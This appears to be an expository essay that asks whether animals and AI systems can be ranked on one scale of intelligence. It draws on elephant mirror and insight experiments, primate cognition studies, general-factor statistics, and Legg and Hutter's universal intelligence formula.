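### The mirror and the box

Experiments on behavior are more direct. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark, it seems to know that the reflection is its own. Two Asian elephants had failed an earlier test, but their mirror was small and out of reach of their trunks. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror almost 2.5 meters square that they could touch and look behind.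 They then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross, in similar paint, on the other. The invisible cross was a control for the smell and feel of the paint.

On the first day, an elephant named Happy touched the visible cross or the skin near it 12 times, while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. She never touched the invisible cross. The other two elephants touched neither, and Happy ignored the marks in later tests.

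Plotnik and colleagues point out that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass the mirror mark test in some studies, and that elephants, which cover themselves in mud and dust, may not care about a small patch of paint. This explanation, based on the elephant's niche, may be correct. But if touching the mark counts as recognition and ignoring it counts as lack of interest, no result could show that elephants lack the ability. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* calls the finding for the species very uncertain because it rests on one elephant. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) still includes Asian elephants among the animals with evidence of self-recognition, along with apes, dolphins, magpies and, to some extent, the cleaner wrasse, a fish.

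A better response to the failures is to use a test that doesn't depend on the animal's interest in paint. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, asked elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and hand the stick to a person. The elephants had to step off the mat before they could hand over the stick. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they did not need to. This is evidence that elephants know where their bodies are in relation to other things, though that is not the same as recognizing a reflection.

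Research on tools has taken a similar course. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that chimpanzees could suddenly work out how to reach bananas with sticks or boxes. Elephants had done poorly at such problems. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues first put fruit outside the bars of an enclosure at the National Zoo in Washington and gave three elephants bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks, but none used one to reach for the fruit.

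The researchers then hung fruit from a cable in the yard and provided both sticks and something to stand on. A seven-year-old male named Kandula had a plastic cube, and the two females had a metal tub. Kandula did nothing useful with the cube for six sessions of about 20 minutes each. In the seventh, he rolled it under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up. He later fetched the cube even when he couldn't see it on entering the yard, and when the researchers took it away, he used a tractor tire or a large ball instead. The females never used the tub in 28 sessions.

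Foerder and colleagues think sticks are a bad test because an elephant uses its trunk to smell and feel for food as well as to grasp it. When an elephant holds a stick, the tip of its trunk curls back and can no longer smell or feel for the food. Kandula, a young elephant, had both sticks and the cube but used only the cube to get the fruit, which supports their explanation. One elephant is not much evidence about a species, though, and Foerder and colleagues admit that psychologists dispute what "insight" means.

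In this study, considering the elephant's niche improved the comparison with apes instead of ruling it out. The elephants still had to get food that was out of reach, and the researchers concluded that elephants can solve this problem as humans and chimpanzees can. The researchers changed the equipment but not the ability they were trying to measure. Anyone who wants to give people and AI systems a fair version of the same test has the same aim.

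### Success and intelligence

Cyanobacteria and elephants can each come out ahead of humans or behind them, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Cyanobacteria | Elephants | Humans | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | About 10²⁷ cells of one genus | About half a million | More than 8 billion | Cyanobacteria, humans, elephants |
| Duration | About 2.7 billion years or more | Several million years | About 300,000 years | Cyanobacteria, elephants, humans |
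| Environmental effect | Added oxygen to the air | Turn woodland into grassland and spread seeds | Have warmed the climate and farmed much of the land | Cyanobacteria, humans, elephants |
| Flexible problem-solving | None that resembles Kandula's | Some | A great deal | Humans, elephants, cyanobacteria |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because cyanobacteria include thousands of species, while elephants are three species and humans are one. Choosing different groups would change the figures, especially for how long each group has existed, since all living things descend from equally ancient ancestors. Comparing AI with a species raises the same difficulty, because "AI" could mean one model or AI as a whole.

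Even with fairer groups, the order would still depend on the measure. That doesn't show that intelligence has no scale, because only the last row of the table has much to do with intelligence. The other rows describe biological success, which Desmond and Haslam emphasize depends little on intelligence. Grasses have spread across very different environments without planning anything, and a virus shut down much of human travel in 2020. If organisms can succeed so well without intelligence, success can't be a measure of it. Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can therefore agree that cyanobacteria do very well as bacteria and still rank them at the bottom.

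### Does every niche have its own intelligence?

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher who models how children learn, makes a stronger claim, about intelligence and not only success. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he rejects a natural ordering of intelligences and says that "each kind of intelligence is suited to its environment". Ants, dogs, birds and humans have evolved to solve different families of problems. Ants can live in extreme heat and among harsh chemicals, which humans are bad at, so human intelligence would not look impressive if we ranked animals by how well they solve ants' problems. Animals that live where vision is useless depend on smell, and most other animals would do badly by their standards. Oudeyer also denies that human intelligence is general, because humans are very bad at many problems.

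Some of these examples concern bodies more than minds. An ant survives the heat largely because of its physiology, while people live in deserts by digging wells and building shade. The examples involving smell are better, because following a scent requires an animal to process information. They show that a ranking changes when we choose different tasks, which is the problem of weights again. But they don't show that this happens with every pair of animals, since one animal could still outperform another at every task, including the other's own.

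The disagreement is partly about what counts as intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes two opposing views at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. David Krakauer, the institute's president, defined intelligence as acquiring representations and rules that help to solve problems, and would call a system intelligent even if it was competent only in a narrow domain. His definition allows biologists to understand each species' problem-solving in its own terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such narrow skill "competence without comprehension". An insect larva, for example, may do something very well without grasping why. For Dennett, intelligence is knowing what to do when you don't know what to do, which requires choosing well among many possible methods.

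Oudeyer's conclusion is easy to accept under Krakauer's definition, because there are then as many kinds of intelligence as there are sets of problems. But under Dennett's definition, an organism perfectly suited to a narrow niche might have very little intelligence, because it never has to choose.

### Elephants and chess

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied an argument of this kind to AI in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that reasoned with symbols about simplified problems, such as board games. Brooks thought it unfair to say that elephants have no intelligence worth studying just because they don't play chess. Elephants perceive and move around in a messy world, and AI research had neglected these abilities. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could do this, but then comparatively little time to produce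 language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once the older abilities are in place. His group built robots in which simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles, ran side by side without a central model of the world. One robot, Herbert, wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drink cans.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made a similar observation in 1988, which Millhouse and colleagues quote. He wrote that computers could easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This was a good prediction for decades. Brooks went further and held that an intelligent system has to connect its representations to the physical world through sensors and movement. But language models have since learned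 to converse and write programs from text, mostly without either. Their training text does come from people with bodies, so someone could reply that the models get this connection indirectly, through us. Oudeyer is more cautious and thinks that whether an intelligence needs a body depends on the problems it has to solve.

Brooks himself ranked abilities by difficulty, using the time evolution took to produce them as a guide, so his argument doesn't really oppose ranking. He objected that most AI researchers had the order backwards.

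### Broad and narrow niches

If every intelligence suits its niche, the variety within that niche matters. A koala can live only where there are eucalyptus trees, while a brown rat can live in a field, a sewer or a ship. As Oudeyer describes it, the human niche is unusually varied. He says its most important feature is other people, whose tools, ideas and rules keep changing, so children have to keep learning new games. Ants also live in societies, but their societies have no cultural evolution of this kind. The ability to deal with problems that no ancestor met is useful in many environments, so Oudeyer's own account provides a reason to rank humans above ants that doesn't simply favor human problems.

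A broad niche is not itself a sign of intelligence. Cyanobacteria live in oceans, hot springs, deserts and Antarctic rocks, but they are many species with different chemistry, and no single bacterium learned to live in all these places. Breadth is better evidence of intelligence when one individual achieves it by learning or working things out, as Kandula did with the tire. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* mentions a story that captive elephants stuff mud into the bells around their necks, possibly so that their handlers can't find them at night. Elephants did not evolve to deal with bells. The story is only an anecdote, but if it is true, this is the kind of behavior Dennett's definition describes.

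Breadth doesn't give a complete ranking either, because two animals may each cope in places where the other can't. Human breadth also depends heavily on culture. A person alone in the Arctic, without the clothing and knowledge that Inuit communities have developed, would probably die quickly. So a contest between an AI system and one person without tools or colleagues would leave out much of what makes humans adaptable.

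### What is an AI system's niche?

In the biological sense, a language model's niche is whatever lets it persist, including electricity, computer chips, engineers and customers who pay enough to cover the costs. But people who want to judge AI in its own niche usually mean the tasks and surroundings that its abilities suit. Selection keeps a wild animal's abilities suited to the conditions it needs to persist, but it does this for AI only as far as people keep the systems that do their tasks well. A company may keep a mediocre system because it is cheap, or withdraw a good one because it is too expensive to run.

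People set most of an AI system's niche. Developers choose the training data and what to reward, customers decide what to use the system for, and governments forbid some uses. Working animals are the nearest parallel. A sheepdog's niche is a farm, and it makes sense to judge the dog by how well it herds sheep, even though that standard comes from what shepherds need rather than from how wolves live. By the same reasoning, it is fair to judge a model sold for writing programs against human programmers.

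Oudeyer would probably agree. He says any machine meant to be intelligent in the human world would have to cope with our changing social and cultural environment. In 2021 he complained that very few benchmarks for one major branch of AI, in which programs learn to make sequences of decisions, involved social interaction. Researchers were therefore developing programs in environments quite unlike the ones the programs would need to handle. Chatbots have changed this to some extent, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people use them by conversing with them.

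Human tasks are only part of AI's niche. Some systems predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, which no one could do by eye, and it would be silly to judge them by how well they converse. A language model's inability to tie shoelaces isn't a fault, though it would be in a robot sold to dress children. But a language model that invents a court case while drafting a legal brief has failed by the standards of its own niche as well as by human standards.

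An AI system's niche can also change much faster than an animal's. A company can use a system to answer customers' questions one week and give it tools to run code on the company's computers the next, without changing its weights. In the model of the Great Oxidation, the cyanobacteria also stayed the same, but they took over when the iron ran short. How well a system functions in its present niche may be a poor guide to what it will do in another.

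## Can animal species be ranked by intelligence?

People who draw a line from a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human to future AI assume that animals can be ranked by intelligence. The assumption is much older than AI. Aristotle arranged living things on what later writers called the ladder of nature, with humans at the top and plants at the bottom. According to *Early comparative psychology*, a chapter of an online textbook, psychologists from Darwin's day until about the 1930s assumed that species fall on a scale from stupidest to brightest.

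In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this idea in an influential critique of animal psychology. According to Macphail's *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), one of their targets was the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one experiment, an animal learned which of two options brought food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switched the rewarded option. Rats got better at adjusting to the switch, but goldfish apparently did not, though Bitterman later withdrew that conclusion about goldfish. Turtles improved, as rats did, when the options differed in position, but not when they differed in appearance. Bitterman took this as a sign that new abilities emerge "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

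Hodos and Campbell replied that no such scale exists. Living species are the tips of branches on a tree, so a goldfish is not an early form of a rat. Their last common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since. Comparing a few living species therefore can't show the stages through which intelligence evolved. In a psychology textbook, Dewey (2007) adds that a slightly cleverer rat would not think like a cat, because cats did not descend from rats.

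This is a good objection to treating living animals as stages, but it doesn't rule out ranking them by ability. Cheetahs are faster than tortoises even though they did not descend from them. Macphail accepted the criticism but still thought it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. The psychologist Gary Greenberg went further and defended a modified version of the ladder, made up of levels of complexity, as a useful guide for comparing species.

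### Macphail's null hypothesis

After surveying the experiments, Macphail wrote in 1982 that no one had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence, of kind or of degree, among vertebrates other than humans. He recommended assuming that there was no difference (the null hypothesis) until someone showed otherwise. He attributed humans' superior intelligence to an inborn ability to acquire language.

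He reasoned that an animal can fail a test without being unintelligent. It may see the stimulus poorly, not want the reward, or lack the hands the task requires. Experimenters can't rule out differences in motivation by making a fish and a rat equally hungry, because nobody knows what equal hunger would mean for two such different animals. Bitterman had suggested repeating each test at many levels of hunger and varying the other conditions in the same way. If the fish failed every time and the rat succeeded under most conditions, the most likely remaining explanation would be a difference in intelligence. This takes a lot of work, and few researchers have done it.

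One of Macphail's examples shows how an apparent difference between species can disappear. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward dropped to 16. They became slower than rats that had only ever received 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms swam just as fast for 4. Bitterman inferred that goldfish, unlike rats, form no expectations. But he later found that goldfish do learn to associate two things they have seen together, such as a color and the direction of a line, and he thought expectations required this kind of learning. In several studies, moreover, rats in a runway showed no such disappointment when experimenters replaced a strong sugar solution with a weak one.

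Macphail wanted consistent failures by a species, across varied conditions, before he would accept that it lacked an ability. Thomas, in a commentary on his article, called this unfair because failures are hard to publish. It is also hard to see what would refute the null hypothesis, since there is always another condition to vary. And a lack of proven differences is weak evidence of equality if the tests are too crude to detect differences. Macphail's answer to this last point was that the same kinds of learning turn up in fish, birds and mammals with very different ways of life, and he thought shared mechanisms were the best explanation.

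A later review, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), accepts Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind, but rejects his claim that they do not differ in degree. It argues that they differ mainly in how carefully researchers have to arrange the conditions before an animal succeeds. If monkeys learn a rule under almost any conditions and pigeons learn it only under a few, the monkeys' ability is more robust. This is a sensible way to turn Macphail's problem into a measurement, but it may overrate monkeys, because experimenters are primates too and probably find it easier to guess what suits a monkey.

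### Two kinds of common factor

Later researchers looked for a ranking by giving animals many tests and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a common factor, usually written *g*, accounts for much of the correlation. But this correlation is among individuals of one species. Species can be ranked this way only if those that do well on one test also tend to do well on others.

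Either pattern can exist without the other. In the invented example below, three animals from each of three species take a maze test and a memory test. Each pair of numbers is an animal's maze score followed by its memory score.

| Species | First case: three animals | Average | Second case: three animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9 | 2 and 8 |
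| Y | 4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4, 5 and 5, 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| Z | 7 and 9, 8 and 8, 9 and 7 | 8 and 8 | 7 and 1, 8 and 2, 9 and 3 | 8 and 2 |

Species can have a clear order even if no animal is better all round than another of its own species. Conversely, every species may have brighter and duller members, but if one species is best at memory and another at mazes, they can't be ranked without deciding how much each test counts. Finding *g* in humans, or in mice, therefore gives no support to a scale that includes both.

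### An order among primates

The best evidence for ranking species by intelligence comes from primates. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) used an earlier analysis that pooled laboratory studies of 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, on nine kinds of problem, such as using tools and reaching around obstacles. Some genera did better than others across the whole range, with great apes near the top, and the analysis used these results to estimate each genus's general ability. Deaner's group then tested which brain measure best predicted those estimates. Overall brain size did better than measures that correct for body size, according to the press release *Bigger is smarter* (2007).

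In an account by Grand Valley State University, where he worked, Deaner said that brain size probably needed some correction for body size, because men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ. He also mentioned elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours, but the comparison of men and women is the better argument because it relies on test results.

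Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species using published reports of behavior rather than laboratory tests. They counted reports of five kinds of behavior: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food, and deceiving other animals. After corrections, including one for how much researchers had studied each species, the five counts were positively correlated. The combined score also correlated with brain volume and with performance in laboratory learning tests. High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

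The agreement between field reports and laboratory tests is impressive, because motivation and awkward equipment should distort the two in different ways. However, a few very capable groups could produce much of the correlation. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds*, which describes the method of counting reports, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins make up 96% of recorded cases of tool use in primates. The correlation also does not prove that there is a single ability, since separate abilities may have evolved together. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, argue that selection acted mainly on the general factor, and they found stronger effects among apes and Old World monkeys than among primates as a whole.

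*A Modular Mind?* reports a less clear ranking, based on the scores of individual animals from seven species (four great apes and three monkeys) on 17 tasks. An animal's species accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores, and how well its species did in a particular domain, such as memory or inhibition, accounted for another 17%. Differences between individuals of the same species accounted for very little. So these primates can be roughly ranked overall, but a species' rank explains no more of the variation than its strengths in particular domains.

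### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) extended the comparison beyond primates, testing 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents and elephants, on two tasks. In the first, the animal learned to find food in one place and then watched the experimenter move it elsewhere. An animal that searched the old place had failed to hold back a habit. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Across species, absolute brain size was again the best predictor of success.

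Critics have questioned what the tasks measure. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Michael Beran objects that stopping a movement is not self-control, which he thinks involves turning down a reward now for a better one later. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether individual animals that did well on one test of inhibition also did well on others. This makes it harder to say what larger-brained species have more of, but it doesn't refute the link with brain size, because, as the invented example shows, species can differ consistently on tests that don't correlate among individuals.

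The link between brain size and success may also be limited to monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyzes the task with the moved food, in which a random choice succeeds a third of the time. Monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance, and brain size predicted success within that group but not among other mammals. However, the sample included 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three birds and one rodent, so an ability or a trend in the other groups would have been hard to detect.

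Some birds do much better on the cylinder task than their brain size would suggest. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three species did as well as great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, great tits, which have brains of about one gram, succeeded in about 80% of trials. Part of the explanation is that a gram of a songbird's brain holds far more neurons than a gram of a monkey's. Among primates, the number of neurons grows in proportion to brain mass (Lefebvre, 2012), so mass is a fair substitute for a neuron count, but this doesn't hold when comparing songbirds with primates.

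Counting neurons doesn't settle the matter either, because parrots also have brains densely packed with neurons and do badly on the cylinder task. Yet parrots, like crows and apes, are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* leaves open whether parrots do badly because they lack self-regulation or because the task is a poor test of it. Macphail had raised the same problem about thirty years earlier.

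### How strong are the factors within species?

Many studies now report a common factor in how individuals of one species perform across different tasks. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, several experiments tested mice on five learning tasks and found a common factor that accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation in performance. The figure for humans is similar, around 40%. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* found a weaker factor in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Honeybees may have a common factor too. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) reanalyzed bees' performance on several learning problems and found a factor that accounted for 47% of the variation when the bees learned by sight and 52% when they learned by smell.

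These percentages sound more impressive than they are. Researchers often obtain them from the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five tests that don't correlate at all, the share is 20%, because each test is a fifth of the total. An average correlation of 0.25 raises it to 40%. With ten tests, reaching 40% requires an average correlation of 0.33. So equal percentages for mice and humans don't show that their test scores are equally correlated.

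In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and estimated an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its score on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. By the formula above, five tests with this average correlation would still produce a factor that accounts for 35% of the variation in scores.

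The true figure could be higher or lower. Animal tests are noisy, which lowers the measured correlations. If only half the variation on each test reflected lasting differences between animals, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be twice as large, at 0.37. But boldness or hunger may help an animal on every test, which would create a correlation that has little to do with intelligence. Most test batteries also leave out social tasks. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave 36 wild Australian magpies three physical tasks and one that involved learning from another bird. Scores on the physical tasks were correlated with each other but not with scores on the social task.

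Even a strong factor within a species wouldn't show how intelligent the species is. As *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, *g* describes a population, not the generality of any one member. A group of equally brilliant people would have no common factor, because there would be no differences for it to explain, while a hive of bees might have a strong one.

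### Does each species have its own abilities?

Researchers who study animals in the wild have long suspected that it is a mistake to look for a general ability. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Lockard, whom Macphail quotes, described what people used to call animal intelligence as a collection of special abilities, each evolved in response to a particular ecological problem. In *On Why There Are So Few Comparisons in Comparative Psychology*, Mackenzie (1989) argued that the belief in general laws of learning had discouraged psychologists from studying in detail how each species copes with its environment.

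Birds that hide food are the clearest examples of specialized ability. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that such abilities usually don't help with problems they didn't evolve to solve. A nutcracker could beat a much more versatile animal at remembering places and lose to it at nearly everything else. Neither animal would outperform the other on every task, even if we were sure which was more versatile.

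Macphail replied to Lockard that whether general abilities exist is a question of fact, and that watching animals in their niches can't answer it. A bird that forages well might have a general ability to learn or only a specialized ability to forage. To find out, researchers have to give it a problem it wouldn't face in the wild. Many species do learn to solve such problems, and Macphail thought it unlikely that so many separate specializations would all happen to produce the same skills as a side effect.

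He also warned that an ecological explanation can fit the facts and still be wrong. A radial maze has several arms leading out from a center, each with food at the end, and an efficient animal visits every arm once. Rats are very good at this. One explanation was that wild rats eat food that runs out quickly, so they evolved a tendency to move on. By that reasoning, pigeons should do worse because they find food repeatedly in the same place, and in one experiment they did. But when other researchers made small changes to the maze and the training, pigeons did as well as the rats had. Rats were also just as efficient when looking for water, which in the wild stays where it is.

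Burkart and colleagues think both sides are partly right. Special abilities can supply information that general reasoning uses, and general learning can produce skills that look inborn. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while chimpanzees from other communities do not, although the two groups don't differ genetically. A fast, effortless skill is therefore not proof of a special adaptation. Burkart and colleagues suggest checking whether the skill varies between individuals and between genetically similar populations, as learned skills should.

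They conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though researchers have done much more to test what the factor means in rodents than in primates. The journal printed 28 commentaries with their review, many of them critical. The psychologist Howard Gardner, known for arguing that people have several separate intelligences, thought it might be more useful to compare species on separate intelligences too. Existing data cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because a weak general ability alongside strong special ones would produce the modest correlations that Poirier and colleagues found.

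### How far does the order extend?

If general and special abilities both exist, a ranking should work best among animals that share most of their special abilities, bodies and senses. Monkeys and apes can all see a grape behind a barrier and reach for it with a hand, so differences in their scores are more likely to come from differences in intelligence. Primates are also the group in which laboratory tests, field reports and brain size broadly agree. Good evidence supports a rough order with great apes above most monkeys, although *A Modular Mind?* suggests that any two closely ranked species could switch places on a different set of tasks.

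Measures that work in one group of animals can fail in others. *A farewell to EQ* compares males and females of primate species in which the sexes differ greatly in size, to estimate how much extra brain a larger body needs. It finds that the brain mass needed grows as body mass to the power of about 0.27, so an animal twice as heavy needs about 21% more brain to be equally clever. The resulting measure fits the results of cognitive studies better than the encephalization quotient (EQ) does. By the same exponent, a 5,000-kilogram elephant would need a brain about 3.2 times as heavy as that of a 70-kilogram person. Its brain is about three times as heavy, so the two come out almost level. Few people would believe this, and there is no particular reason why a figure from primates should hold for elephants.

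Direct tests across distantly related groups are more informative, but they don't produce a clear ranking. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports results from eight hand-raised ravens given a large battery of tests adapted from primate research. By four months of age, the ravens performed similarly to adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantities, causes and social skills, but not on spatial tests. The sample is small and unusual, but it would still be hard to defend ranking ravens clearly above or below chimpanzees. Across vertebrates, the evidence supports at most a partial order.

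Humans are the exception, since even Macphail thought we can solve a much wider range of problems than any other animal. But the human lead is uneven. In an earlier study with the same primate battery, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones, though the social tests may have favored the children because the experimenters were human. If Macphail was right that language accounts for the human lead, the step from chimpanzee to human differs in kind from any step between a mouse and a chimpanzee, and a line through all three gives little indication of what would lie beyond humans.

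## Can one formula rank every possible agent?

An animal may fail a test because of its body, its senses or its indifference to the reward, which is one reason nobody can say whether a raven is cleverer than a chimpanzee. A definition of intelligence that mentioned no body, sense or species would avoid this difficulty. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a definition as an equation, which they wanted to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks a person against other people, and the population of machines changes with every new product. Their equation gives each system a number that does not depend on how other systems perform, and they claimed that it allows "direct comparisons between different agents on a single scale".

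### How the score is built

Legg and Hutter first define intelligence in ordinary words, as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then express each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule, π, giving the probability of each action after any history of earlier signals and actions. The rule may describe a computer program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, it sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. The best rule is always to guess one head if the coins are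 fair, but a good agent notices if they are biased and changes its guess. Rewards take the place of instructions because some agents, such as flies, can't understand instructions.

The agent's performance in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid fixing a general rule for weighing early rewards against late ones, Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment therefore has its own balance between early and late rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

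The last step is to combine the results from different environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

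To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine. A reference machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is 2^(−K(μ)). The whole formula is

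Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for the agent's universal intelligence. It is the sum (Σ), over all environments, of the agent's expected reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight.

Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a practical test. They also ignore how an agent works inside, so a gigantic table of ready-made answers would score as high as a clever program that behaved the same way.

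### Why Deep Blue scores below a simple learner

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of its observations, the action it took after each one and the reward that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has worked best after the same observation, and otherwise it acts at random. The program would play chess very badly, but it has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue.

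Deep Blue earns nearly all the reward available in the chess environment, but describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 300 bits. Perfect play would then add 2^(−300) to Deep Blue's score, which is less than 1/10⁹⁰. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe and rewards the agent for pressing the better of two buttons has a weight of 1/1,024. The basic learner soon finds the better button, but Deep Blue doesn't, because it can only play chess.

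This agrees with the common view that a chess program is narrow. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rewrote it. The measure also ranks better learners above worse ones. A program that remembers its last two steps can discover that alternating between two actions brings more reward, which the basic learner cannot. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

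Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialized for information from the human senses. They suggested that our universal intelligence might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that this was because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. People can also make little use of language or their schooling in this kind of test, so it is a poor guide to how they would compare with a machine in a job.

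### How a change of machine can reverse the order

The shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness give the example that environments made of lists have short programs in Lisp, which handles lists well, while environments with logical rules have short programs in Prolog, which is based on logic. Changing the reference machine therefore changes the weights, and this can change which of two agents ranks higher.

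Suppose there are only three environments. The table shows what agents A and B earn in each, and the complexity and weight of each environment on two reference machines.

| Environment | A earns | B earns | On the first machine | On the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit, weight 1/2 | 3 bits, weight 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, weight 1/4 | 1 bit, weight 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 bits, weight 1/8 | 2 bits, weight 1/4 |

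On the first machine, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.3/8 = 0.5375, and B scores 0.3/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.7/8 = 0.4375. On the second, A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.2875, and B scores 0.3/8 + 0.8/2 + 0.7/4 = 0.6125. The formula therefore ranks A as more intelligent on the first machine and B as more intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem seems to limit how much the choice of reference machine matters. Any reference machine can run programs written for another if it also has a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians in this field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. This works well for long strings of data, because a fixed number of bits matters less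 as the string gets longer.

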